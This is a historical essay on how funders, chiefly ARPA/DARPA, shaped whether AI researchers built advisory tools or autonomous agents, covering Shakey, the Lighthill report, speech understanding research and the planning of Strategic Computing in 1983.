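# How funders steered AI research toward tools or autonomous agents, from the 1960s to 2026

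## Tools, agents and the ways a funder can steer research

Since the early 1960s, funders have paid for two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). One kind helps a person decide, for example by suggesting a plan to a naval staff or drafting a letter. The other acts by itself, as a driverless vehicle does. The first large investor was arguably the US Department of Defense, whose advanced research agency began in 1958 as ARPA and has been called DARPA for most of the time since 1972. Companies and private investors came later and now spend far more. How far did these funders decide which kind of AI researchers built?

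DARPA's Strategic Computing programme provides unusually good evidence. It spent an extra $1 billion on computing research between 1983 and 1993 in the hope of achieving machine intelligence, and paid for both a driverless vehicle, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, and several advisory systems at the same time. Roland and Shiman (2002) tell the programme's history in *Strategic Computing*, using interviews and agency papers, many of which they found in the garages and attics of former staff.

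### Who decides and who acts

A tool is an AI system that gives a person information, advice or a draft, and leaves the decision and the action to that person. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. (Programmers also use the word "tool" for something an agent can call on, such as a web browser or calculator.) Both kinds include narrow and general systems, which differ in the range of tasks they can do.

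| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A route planner proposes a way and the driver drives | A self-driving vehicle chooses the way and drives it |
| **General** | A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject | A computer-using agent clicks and types its way through many kinds of task |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems separately on autonomy, generality, efficacy and the complexity of their goals. Their four examples fall into three of the table's cells. A Waymo car drives itself but does nothing else, and AlphaGo, which plays only Go, belongs in the same cell. ChatGPT-3.5 can discuss almost anything but cannot act on what it writes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once Anthropic had connected it to a computer, could view screenshots, move a cursor and click.

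Generality and autonomy may still rise together in practice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which higher levels of autonomy become possible as systems grow more general. A funder who pays for a more general chatbot might therefore get much of an agent's autonomy without asking for it.

Many systems fall between tool and agent, and engineers have graded that range for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank, who set out ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades recent software by what people still control. In a multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, and the system chooses which to use, when and how. At the top of the scale, the system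 writes and runs new code.

With newer products, the user or the developer can often choose the level of autonomy, so the same model can be a tool or an agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, show this with a single computer-using model, a fixed set of software and one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the tool end of the range, the user is an "operator" who plans the work, while the system suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand. A "collaborator" edits the system's draft plan and does some of the tasks, perhaps the data analysis. A "consultant" comments on work that the system leads, and can pause it but not take it over. The system contacts an "approver" only when it is stuck or needs permission for something risky. At the agent end, an "observer" can only watch.

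Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. That seems partly right. A developer can always make a capable system stop and ask, but a weak system can safely run alone only on simple, well-defined jobs. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy a developer can safely choose.

### The funder's levers

A funder can steer research toward tools or agents most directly by naming the application. An agency that asks for a driverless vehicle is asking for an agent, because the vehicle must drive itself, while one that asks for a planner to help a naval staff is asking for a tool. Two DARPA officials disagreed for years about whether to choose applications first. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, favoured "technology push", which meant funding general research and looking for uses as results appeared. Robert Cooper, the agency's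 director, favoured "demand pull", which meant choosing a use and then funding the research it needed. Cooper believed that Congress and the armed services would pay only for a stated product.

A funder can also steer research by setting the tests. In DARPA's speech-recognition work, the programme manager Charles Wayne defined a standard library of spoken sounds. Contractors ran their systems on samples supplied by DARPA at annual meetings, which Barry Boehm, who headed the office, called "bake-offs". Some projects also had to pass a scheduled public test, called a demonstration milestone. Tests can favour agents even when nobody intends it. Current benchmarks measure how accurately a system completes a task by itself and give no credit for consulting the user, which Feng and colleagues suspect is partly why developers keep automating whole tasks.

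A funder can create a market by choosing contractors and buying their products. Stephen Squires, who managed DARPA's work on computer architecture, backed machines that divide a problem among a great many processors. DARPA paid Thinking Machines and Intel to develop them, then bought the results and supplied them to its researchers. By 1993 the two firms held about two-thirds of the commercial market for such machines, which critics attributed to DARPA's favouritism. Congress's auditors reported that the agency had taken no part in major purchases of rivals' new machines. They also found the software too primitive to make the computers useful. DARPA's purchases had supported Thinking Machines but could not create demand among other customers, and the firm filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

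A funder that requires a paying user gives that user part of the decision. DARPA called handing a result to a military service or company a "transition", and it often had to win over the recipient. In one trial with the navy, a submarine carried a DARPA-supported parallel computer to sea to calculate the movements of targets. The computer ran more than six times faster than other methods, and the trial convinced the navy. A service with its own budget can also refuse a project, no matter how much the research agency likes it.

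A funder can also steer research by choosing which projects to renew. Squires gave small sums to good ideas and larger ones to projects that had shown they could grow, up to a proof of concept. This takes less foresight than naming an application ten years ahead. But a funder who renews only what works is following the results at least as much as leading them, so it is hard to say afterwards who steered the research.

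### Three explanations for what researchers built

Strategic Computing produced useful planning systems for the navy, but DARPA cancelled the Autonomous Land Vehicle. One possible explanation for a result like this is that DARPA, or the services it hoped to please, wanted advice more than autonomy and funded research accordingly. Another is that researchers shaped the funder's agenda by persuading officials to want what the researchers already hoped to build. The limits of the technology may also have determined the result, because computers of the 1980s could apply a planner's rules but could not detect a road well enough.

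Roland and Shiman lean toward technology as the explanation, writing that "the program went where the technology allowed it to go." They find that expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, succeeded in planning, while computer vision made no comparable progress. But their history also contains good evidence for the other two explanations. Squires's money helped establish a kind of computer that many experts had doubted. They also write that Kahn conceived the programme as a source of patronage for "his professional family" of computer researchers. Kahn had come to the agency from one of its contractors, and people in the field moved freely between government, universities and firms, so the same person was often a funder at one time and a researcher at another.

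Researchers could also get DARPA to fund work it had resisted. Intel built a parallel computer called Delta under a DARPA contract to test new communications hardware. Scientists liked it and wanted a larger version, but DARPA resisted because it had not set out to build a production machine. DARPA added $9.3 million only after a group of users had raised money for the larger machine.

A project's failure also doesn't prove that the technology was not ready, because a project can fail when the people in charge keep leaving. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing, none of which lasted long.

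### Forman, Kevles and the physicists

Historians of physics have argued over the same problem, about larger sums. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) reviewed figures that the historian Paul Forman assembled in 1987. American funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96 per cent of it in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, counting the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body responsible for nuclear weapons. The share rose even though the United States had set up a civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

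Forman concluded that physicists had enjoyed only "the illusion of autonomy", and that society had used them far more than they had used it. Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, saw physics flourish under the same patronage, in particle physics as well as in fields close to weapons, and called the result a diversification. Both accept that the military paid, but they differ on whether its money diverted research from the course physicists would otherwise have chosen. Even a budget share of 98 per cent doesn't show what the same people would have done with the same sum from a different patron.

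Case studies help more, though they do not all support the same conclusion. Physics Today's *Cold War science* reports Benjamin Wilson's argument that the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to the field of nonlinear optics. This supports Forman, but *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) describes how the physicist Marlan Scully did applied research and studied the foundations of physics in the same years, with each contributing to the other. Scully worked in quantum optics, one of the fields that critics of military funding had cited as prime examples of distortion.

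*The politics of big science in the Cold War* (Wang, 1995) reconstructs a more useful case, because all three explanations have a place in it. In April 1957 physicists at Stanford University asked three federal agencies at once for a two-mile electron accelerator, at $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. They gave little reason beyond its value to their own field. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the project's leaders, sat on several advisory groups in Washington and became a consultant to the president's science advisers, who backed the machine. So researchers chose the project and lobbied for it. The Atomic Energy Commission supported big accelerators to keep ahead of the Soviet Union, and it held out until it could fund this one alone and on its own financial terms. President Eisenhower announced in May 1959 that he would ask Congress for $100 million. The accelerator had to be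 straight for a physical reason, since electrons lose a great deal of energy when they travel in circles.

Seen this way, the explanations partly answer different questions: who wanted the thing, why someone agreed to pay for it, and why it took the form it did. People can argue for years over who "really" steered the research if one side is asking who wanted it and the other is asking why it took that form.

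In *Defending Cold War Science*, Audra Wolfe warns that historians who trace funding see the research that the military cared about but miss much of the rest. They also cannot explain from financial records why officials thought that science would win the Cold War.

### What the records can show

Dates are a good first check on whether funders or researchers led. If a technique is already popular among academics when it appears in a funder's call for proposals, researchers probably led. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, found this order in Pentagon calls. The inference is weaker if the same funder's earlier grants had made the technique popular.

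Comparisons are better evidence. If an agency paid for both tools and agents in the same years and only one kind worked, the agency's wishes alone don't explain the result well, unless it tried less hard with the other. If similar technology became different products for different payers, the payers look more important. Whether work continued after its funding ended also matters. MIT's speech-recognition group found commercial partners to replace its Strategic Computing funds, so its work did not depend on DARPA's wishes alone. If a recent model can already do a job at either end of Feng and colleagues' range, technical limits cannot explain why customers get it as an agent.

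The documents need careful reading because most were written for purposes other than informing historians, such as winning approval for a plan. When Roland and Shiman cited one document to the advisers on their project, the advisers dismissed it as cooked for Congress. The historians asked for any document from the programme that could be taken at face value, and the advisers could not think of one. Interviews are slanted too. Kahn urged the two historians to concentrate on the technology and discount the people and the politics, and a history written that way would inevitably favour the third explanation.

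A solicitation, a funder's published call for research proposals, shows what officials hoped to fund but not who won the money or what they did with it. Contract files name the winners and sometimes include progress reports. At DARPA, however, funds often moved between projects without being fully recorded in the files that Roland and Shiman saw.

Budget figures are less certain than they look. DARPA's accounts list $1,000,417,775.68 for Strategic Computing, without showing whether the agency had spent the money or only committed it. Secret funds also moved in and out of the budget, and a former official could only estimate that the inflows and outflows roughly cancelled out. The programme kept receiving money under the same name after its managers had given up on machine intelligence and turned to fast numerical computing.

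Company accounts can show what customers paid and what the firm spent, but they seldom separate tools from agents. Product labels are little help. Mitchell and colleagues found sellers using "agent" for anything from a single reply to a prompt to a customer-service system that works through many steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the software company Salesforce aimed to deploy "one billion agents" by the end of 2025. Such a count doesn't measure how much the software does before a person has to approve it, which depends on how customers set the product up and how often they step in.

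## 1962–1980: open-ended grants, then demands for military use

For most of the 1960s, ARPA funded both tools and agents, and largely let researchers choose between them. The money came from its Information Processing Techniques Office, set up in 1962. The office's first head, J. C. R. Licklider, had already published an argument for building tools.

### Licklider's partnership

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people and computers should think together. People would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between. To show the need for this, Licklider cited an informal study of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, in which he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech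 through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent hours making the figures comparable and then saw the answer in seconds.

The computers of 1960 were little help with this, because a user had to work out the whole problem in advance and then wait. Licklider imagined a commander in battle who describes his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and receives a 20-foot sheet of numbers next week, after the battle is over. A useful partner would have to answer at once. Because a large computer cost far too much for one person to use alone, this required time-sharing, in which many people use one machine at the same time. Licklider also wanted better memory, programming languages and displays. Besides clerical work, the computer would do some advising, such as making elementary evaluations of suggested courses of action.

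Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking eventually. He cited an Air Force study group that expected it to take until 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military value. If a partnership between people and computers took five years to develop, that left 15 years to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". These views gave him good reason to fund tools for the near future and agents for later.

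### Grants with few conditions

Researchers had started on AI before ARPA had an office for it. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) reports that the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, and that the Air Force paid for one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. It also reports that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine at MIT through a word-of-mouth agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory. ARPA therefore funded, on a much larger scale, an agenda that researchers had largely set.

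ARPA attached few conditions to its grants. Project MAC, a time-sharing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford spent $9.2 million of ARPA's money in the ten years from June 1963, 43 per cent on staff and 26 per cent on computing equipment. Licklider justified AI to the agency as a key to better command-and-control systems, but he and his immediate successors supported work on theorem proving, language, graphics and "intelligent automata".

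Fikes and Garvey (2020) write in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that for the first 10 to 15 years, the leading researchers could work with almost no regard to immediate applications. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University recalled that ARPA built up the field "in whatever fashion we thought best". Both accounts come from people who benefited, and Fikes worked on Shakey, so some nostalgia is likely, but Project MAC's loose budget supports them. ARPA was much more selective about whom it funded. Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) formed a top tier, and other universities got less.

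SRI had both a tool project and an agent project. Licklider's office supported Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart's 1962 report describes an imagined architect designing a building at a screen while the computer does the calculations and keeps track of the drawings. In 1968 he demonstrated a working system with a mouse, linked documents, word processing and remote collaboration. The user made every decision in Engelbart's system, while another SRI group was using ARPA money to build a robot that would make its own.

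### Shakey

The robot group sent in its proposal in January 1965. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Peter Hart, one of the builders, recalls that SRI offered to develop "intelligence automata" for "reconnaissance applications". But Charles Rosen, who drove the proposal, mainly wanted a test bed for combining all the branches of AI. The first project report, from 1966, has a similar emphasis. Its goals, reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), were to build a machine that could "function independently in realistic environments" and improve with experience. ARPA could still see such a machine as a future scout.

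Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a rangefinder and "cat-whisker" sensors that detected bumps. It had no arm, so it moved objects by pushing them. The computer was too big for the robot to carry, so it controlled Shakey by radio. SRI completed one version in 1969 and a much more capable one in 1971, with a larger computer and mostly new software. NASA managed one of the contracts. In their final report to the agency, *Research and Applications*, Raphael, Duda and colleagues describe the 1971 system as controlling a robot that "plans, learns, and carries out tasks autonomously" in a real laboratory.

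The team had arranged a real laboratory to suit the camera. The rooms had pale walls, plain floors and even lighting that almost eliminated shadows. They held large boxes and wedges in red, grey or white. The team had tried black paint for contrast, but it reflected too little light for the rangefinder. A dark strip along the bottom of the walls helped the robot detect where the floor ended and correct its estimate of its position.

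The software had several layers. The lowest gave simple commands, such as to roll forward or tilt the camera. Above these were routines for jobs such as going through a doorway, each written as a list of conditions with an action beside each one. The computer read down the list to the first condition that was true, carried out its action and started again from the top. For a doorway, the list went roughly like this:

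1. If the robot is in front of the door and the door is open, go through.
2. If it is near the door and the door is open, line up with it.
3. If it is near the door and can't tell whether the door is open, take a picture.
4. If the door is closed, give up and report failure.
5. Otherwise, drive to the door.

The computer rechecked the list after every action, so a crooked approach led to another attempt instead of a crash into the door frame.

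A planning program called STRIPS put these routines in order. It worked from logical statements describing the rooms, doors and boxes, 170 of them in one set of experiments. For each action, STRIPS had a list of what had to be true beforehand and what would become true or stop being true afterwards. To block a doorway with a box, for example, the robot had to be in the same room as the box. Afterwards, the doorway was no longer clear and the robot was next to the box. STRIPS compared the goal with the present situation and chose an action that would remove a difference between them. If the robot could not yet take that action, STRIPS made the missing conditions new goals and worked backwards until it found an action the robot could take at once.

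The project's reports show how the whole system works through a pair of tasks, written as a plan with expected results. Someone types an English sentence telling the robot to block a certain door with box 2. STRIPS finds a plan with five steps: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box into place. While the robot is on its way, the experimenters put another box in front of the second door. The camera detects it, and a vision program measures it, names it "BOX3" and adds it to the description of the rooms. STRIPS has stored the plan with blanks in place of particular doors and rooms, so the program that supervises the plan can fill them with a different route, and the robot finishes the job without a new plan. For the second task, clearing BOX3 out of the way, STRIPS reuses part of the same plan.

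This makes Shakey an agent, though a narrow one. A person supplied the goal, and the system chose the actions and corrected them when something went wrong. It was nowhere near being a scout. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher, remembers it "slowly and laboriously" working out its moves, and guesses that it never covered a kilometre in total. The team had planned to borrow existing vision methods rather than do major research on vision, but found very few. It judged the first step towards a general ability to see to be "very small indeed".

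### Mansfield and Heilmeier

ARPA's funding terms began to change while SRI was still working on the first Shakey. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts became head of the Information Processing Techniques Office and gave AI its own budget line, divided into subprogrammes. Officials then had to defend AI by name to the Defense Department, the White House and Congress.

In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment as part of the law authorising defence spending for 1970. Many people were angry about the Vietnam War and about how much university science the military paid for. The amendment barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent" relationship to a specific military function or operation. It applied only to 1970 funds. The following year Congress required only a potential relationship, and let the Secretary of Defense decide whether one existed.

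It continued to influence funding after its original wording was no longer in force. According to the National Research Council, some of the military's basic research declined quickly, and several computing programmes moved to the civilian National Science Foundation. Roberts and his successors had to justify AI by its immediate use to the military. AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", but the agency asked those laboratories for more interim reports and more tangible results.

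George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA, made such demands routine after becoming DARPA's director in 1975. He expected anyone proposing a project to answer a short list of questions:

- What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
- How do people handle the problem now, and where do their methods fall short?
- What would you do differently, and why should it work?
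- Who cares, and what difference will success make?
- What are the risks, how much will it cost and how long will it take?
- Which "exams", halfway through and at the end, will show whether the project is working?

Nothing in the list put agents at a disadvantage to tools. Researchers proposing a robot scout could easily have answered "who cares?", since it could keep soldiers out of danger. They would have had trouble with the questions about cost, date and exams. In 1975 the best robot needed specially painted boxes, so nobody could have given a credible date for one that could find its way across a battlefield.

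### What ended Shakey's funding

Work on Shakey stopped in 1972, before several of the events usually blamed for its end. The National Research Council attributes a shift of DARPA money away from robotics to James Lighthill's critical report on British AI and to an American panel that followed it, but Lighthill's report came out in 1973. Heilmeier took over DARPA in 1975. These events may help explain why DARPA didn't fund a successor to Shakey in the 1970s, but they can't have caused the end of the original project. The Mansfield Amendment came early enough to be a cause, but ARPA kept funding the project, including its new software, for more than two years afterwards.

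Feigenbaum, in Kuipers and colleagues, gives the simpler explanation that the agency's interest shifted from robots to speech and "knowledge-based systems", programs that rely on a large store of facts about one subject. SRI's documents fit this explanation well. *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, a lecture from February 1972 (Raphael, 1972), credits ARPA contract DAHC04-72-C-0008. The same number is on the cover of *Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, Brain and colleagues, 1974), a progress report for October 1972 to March 1974. So ARPA ended the robot project but kept funding the people who had built the robot.

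Hart, Fikes and colleagues (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, announced a new goal, building a "computer-based consultant". They chose it to give their research on planning and vision a specific focus. *Plan for a Computer-Based Consultant System* (Nilsson, Agin and colleagues, 1974) laid out a five-year project to develop a system that would guide an apprentice through checking and repairing electromechanical equipment. The system would be a tool, because the apprentice would do the repairs.

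The 1972 wording suggests that the researchers, not ARPA, chose the consultant as the new goal. But a contractor who sees a sponsor losing interest in robots may well change goals before being told to, and a progress report would look the same either way. ARPA was still interested in how machines could reason and plan, but much less in robot hardware. The consultant suited both sides because it needed much of the same research as Shakey. *Progress on a Computer Based Consultant* (Hart, 1975) reported early results in problem-solving, vision and language, all of which the team had also worked on for Shakey.

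DARPA then cancelled the consultant before it was finished, which suggests that the agency was not simply choosing tools over agents.

### Speech understanding, 1971–1976

The largest new AI project of these years, the Speech Understanding Research programme, could serve either tools or agents, because a computer that understands speech could take questions for an adviser or orders for a robot. Roberts started the programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, whose chairman thought it would be impossible. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room, on a restricted subject. The system had to understand at least 90 per cent of what people said, and take no more than a few times as long as the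 speech itself on the fast computers that the advisers expected by 1976.

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to follow it with five more. According to the National Research Council, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems at the end, and the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated one. A fourth, by SRI and the System Development Corporation, was never tested. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy performed best, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and about 5 per cent of the test sentences misinterpreted. It achieved this partly by accepting only a fixed range of sentences, stored as paths through one large network, which left far fewer possibilities to consider than a human listener has.

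DARPA and the researchers argued at the end about whether Harpy had passed, because they had not settled all the details of the test at the start. Some of the agency's managers thought the programme had failed, and DARPA dropped the second five years. Licklider thought the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Mark Stefik, an AI researcher, later saw the case as a warning against imposing short-term goals on a young field.

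It seems to me too simple to blame the goals alone.

A practical system was still a long way off. Two of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, James and Janet Baker, moved to IBM in 1975 and built a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary, but it took about an hour to decode a single sentence, too slow for a commander to use. IBM and other companies kept working on speech without the DARPA programme, and the statistical methods the Bakers had used at Carnegie Mellon later became the basis of commercial dictation software. When DARPA returned to speech in 1984, its managers agreed on the tests with the researchers in advance.

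### The Lighthill report

Britain had a similar argument with a harsher result. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university science, asked Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, to survey the field. His report came out in 1973.

Lighthill sorted the work into three categories, A, B and C. A was advanced automation, meaning machines for particular jobs in industry, science or defence. C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. B stood for both "building robots" and the "bridge" that such robots were supposed to form between A and C. He thought that A and C had sensible aims, despite some disappointing results, and that B had failed. General-purpose programs coped with small, artificial problems, but the number of possibilities to search grew explosively as the problems became more realistic.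 He credited AI's successes to knowledge of the particular subject and to older disciplines.

Lighthill objected mainly to robots whose purpose was to show general intelligence. He had no objection to a narrow agent that did one job well, since his Category A included machines that replace people altogether.

McCarthy replied that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main aim, which was to study how problem-solving works, whether or not the results were useful in a factory or resembled a brain. Donald Michie, who led robot research at Edinburgh, defended the work in print and, with McCarthy, in a televised debate against Lighthill. They had a point about the categories, since a field can have scientific aims of its own. But this was a poor answer to the explosion of possibilities, a real obstacle that Shakey's makers had avoided by keeping the robot's world small.

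The Edinburgh robot project lost its funding, and British AI research continued at only a few universities. The report's effect in the United States is less clear. The National Research Council cites the sociologist James Fleck, who believed the report sharpened the focus of American research. It also cites Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later worked at DARPA and who said "it didn't affect this country".

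### More tools, or just less research?

In Britain, the demand for usefulness mostly reduced the amount of AI research. In the United States, DARPA kept funding the main laboratories, and some of their work moved from agents to tools. SRI's shift from Shakey to the consultant is the clearest case. In 1974, three of Shakey's developers, Richard Duda, Hart and Nils Nilsson, also began work on Prospector, a program that advised geologists about mineral deposits.

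However, researchers had started building tools of this kind before anyone demanded them. Fikes and Garvey date Dendral, a Stanford program that helped chemists work out the structure of molecules, to 1965, four years before the Mansfield Amendment. NASA gave it an early grant and ARPA supported it later. By the mid-1970s such programs were producing results that chemists could use, while robots were still pushing boxes. A funder who wanted results soon would have moved towards programs that gave advice, even without a preference for them.

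The consultant was also easier to finish than a robot, because the apprentice could do the manual work and supply much of the eyesight and common sense. Researchers could therefore leave out some of the hardest parts of the problem, but that was not enough to save SRI's project.

The demand for military use sometimes favoured autonomous agents over tools. SRI had pitched Shakey as a step towards reconnaissance, and DARPA resumed large-scale AI funding in 1983 with Strategic Computing and spent some of the money on the Autonomous Land Vehicle.

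## 1981–1984: how DARPA chose the applications of Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing began as a proposal for general computing research. DARPA did not settle on its applications until 1983, when it chose a driverless vehicle for the army, a pilot's aid for the air force and a planning system for the navy.

### Kahn's proposal and Cooper's doubts

Robert Kahn became head of the Information Processing Techniques Office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. According to Roland and Shiman, applied work took 58 per cent of the office's money by fiscal 1980, up from about 40 per cent at the start of the 1970s, largely because of Heilmeier's demands for practical results. Kahn wanted to restore basic research. He thought microelectronics, computers with many processors and AI were close to major advances.

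Robert Cooper became DARPA's director in July 1981, early in Ronald Reagan's presidency. Jimmy Carter had proposed raising the 1982 defence budget by $26.4 billion, and Reagan asked for another $32.6 billion. Cooper had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and was used to engineering projects with a fixed goal and a schedule. He asked his staff for ideas, and Kahn suggested a large new computing programme.

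In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers capable of human intelligence. In his first written proposal, from September 1982, Kahn cited competition with Japan as the reason to spend between $648 million and $730 million over six years. Most of this would pay for chips, fast computers and what he called "generic applications", meaning AI abilities such as understanding speech or images. Particular uses would mostly come later, and he expected only one or two to get far within the six years. His examples included photo interpretation, planning and scheduling, a pilot's assistant and robotics. Most were tools, but Kahn was not yet asking anyone to choose between tools and agents.

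Cooper liked the idea but did not think he could sell it in that form. Members of Congress and their aides had been friendly when he sounded them out, but they wanted a clearer proposal. He needed to tell them what the money would give a commander, and by when. Kahn thought nobody could honestly answer that. He compared it to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe, before they set out, what they would find.

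The comparison with Lewis and Clark works better for dates than for purposes. They could not have described the country ahead, but they knew they were looking for a route to the Pacific. Cooper could reasonably ask Kahn for a similarly clear goal, though he also wanted the schedule.

Kahn made some concessions in his next draft, in May 1983. It named a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an autonomous underwater vehicle, but set aside only $130.5 million of the first phase's $689 million for applications, or 19 per cent. Cooper still thought it had too much about what DARPA could do for computers and too little about what computers could do for the armed services. While Kahn was in hospital for surgery later that year, Cooper assigned the rewrite to Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just come to DARPA from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Kahn found the new version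 "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to add the schedules Cooper wanted, but only if the document named no author.

### The plan of October 1983

DARPA dated the finished plan, *Strategic Computing: New-Generation Computing Technology*, 28 October 1983. It arranged the programme in layers, from the overall goal down to shared equipment:

1. The goal, a broad base of "machine intelligence technology"
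2. Three military applications
3. Intelligent functions, such as vision, speech, natural language and expert systems
4. Computer designs, including machines with many processors
5. Microelectronics
6. Infrastructure, such as networks, research computers and access to chip factories

Kahn had drawn much the same layers in May, and expected progress to start at the bottom, with better chips allowing better computers and then better AI. The October version instead set requirements starting with the application, which determined the intelligent functions DARPA needed. Those functions determined the computers, and the computers determined the chips.

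DARPA wanted the vehicle, for example, to travel up to 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour and report what it found. The agency estimated that route planning and navigation would take an expert system that had about 6,500 rules and applied 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems averaged about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Vision would need at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 250 times what the most powerful conventional computers could do. The computing hardware had to fit into 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt, so the vehicle also needed new chips.

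As Roland and Shiman point out, this scheme required the people building the vehicle to start designing it before the computers and vision programs existed. They could wait for research that might never succeed, or buy ordinary equipment and leave the researchers with little to work toward.

DARPA's plan listed eight considerations for choosing applications:

- The application should greatly improve defence in realistic combat.
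- It should demand ambitious but feasible performance from the new technology.
- Building it should teach engineers something new about AI software, such as planning or navigation.
- It should test the technology at full scale.
- It should provide a stable, accessible and visible place for experiments.
- It should draw on the equipment and experienced people of an existing military programme where possible.
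- The chosen mix should involve the army, navy and air force.
- The application should help transfer the technology to the services.

None of the eight criteria concerns how much a machine should decide for itself. The second probably helped the vehicle get chosen, because it needed better computer vision than anyone had. The sixth helped the naval planner, because DARPA and the navy were already trying out expert systems on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*.

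DARPA promised both autonomous agents and tools on the first page of the introduction. Machines would do complex tasks "with little human intervention, or even with complete autonomy", and citizens would have machines as "capable associates". The agency presented both as products of the same technology and did not say which it wanted more.

In the detailed descriptions, even the advisory systems would do some things by themselves. DARPA wrote that the Pilot's Associate would complement the pilot, not replace him. But if he had arranged it beforehand, the system could act on its own, for example by adjusting the aircraft's controls after damage to a wing. The naval system was closer to a pure tool. It would suggest what the enemy might intend, simulate possible responses and explain its reasoning. Once the commander had chosen a response, it would write the operations plan and send it out.

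### One application for each service

Kahn had wanted an underwater vehicle partly because it would need only simple controls and would have no terrain or obstacles to deal with. But the navy already had highly classified research on underwater navigation, so Kahn reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the army.

Choosing a land vehicle made the agent much harder to build, because it had to tell a road from a ditch, and a boulder from a shadow, while moving. DARPA had tied its main test of autonomy to computer vision for reasons that had little to do with whether vision was ready. The vehicle's later troubles are good evidence about driving with 1980s cameras and computers, but weaker evidence about agents in general.

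The historians Roland and Shiman credit the idea of an autonomous land vehicle to Azriel Rosenfeld, a computer vision researcher at the University of Maryland whose group DARPA had long funded, rather than to the army. Clinton Kelly, who ran robotics projects at DARPA, helped define the applications at Cooper's request and was delighted to include robots. Kelly wanted the vehicle to walk until colleagues convinced him that legs would add engineering problems for little gain. Roland and Shiman conclude that neither Kahn nor Cooper listened very carefully to what the armed services wanted.

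The air force had more influence over its own project. It already ran laboratories that were exploring AI, and its scientists and engineers in Dayton, Ohio, did most of the planning for the Pilot's Associate. For the navy's project, researchers at Carnegie Mellon proposed continuing their earlier work for aircraft carriers, and DARPA then persuaded the navy to take part.

So service politics mostly meant giving each service a project, and had much less to do with each service choosing between a tool and an agent. The October plan supports this reading. In it, DARPA said that an underwater vehicle might still replace the land vehicle, and that a planner for land combat might replace the naval one. With both changes, the navy would have had the vehicle and the army the planner, but each service would still have had one project, and the programme would still have had one agent and two advisory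 systems.

### What the first three years' money was for

The plan's budget gives a better idea of DARPA's priorities than its descriptions of robots and pilots. These are the planned amounts in millions of dollars, with each one's share of the year's total:

| | Fiscal 1984 | Fiscal 1985 | Fiscal 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 (12%) | 15 (16%) | 27 (18%) |
| Technology base | 26 (52%) | 50 (53%) | 83 (55%) |
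| Infrastructure | 16 (32%) | 27 (28%) | 36 (24%) |
| Programme support | 2 (4%) | 3 (3%) | 4 (3%) |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

The "technology base" consists of the intelligent functions, the computers and the chips. DARPA planned to spend 16 per cent of the budget on applications, both in 1985 ($15 million of $95 million) and over the three years as a whole ($48 million of $295 million).

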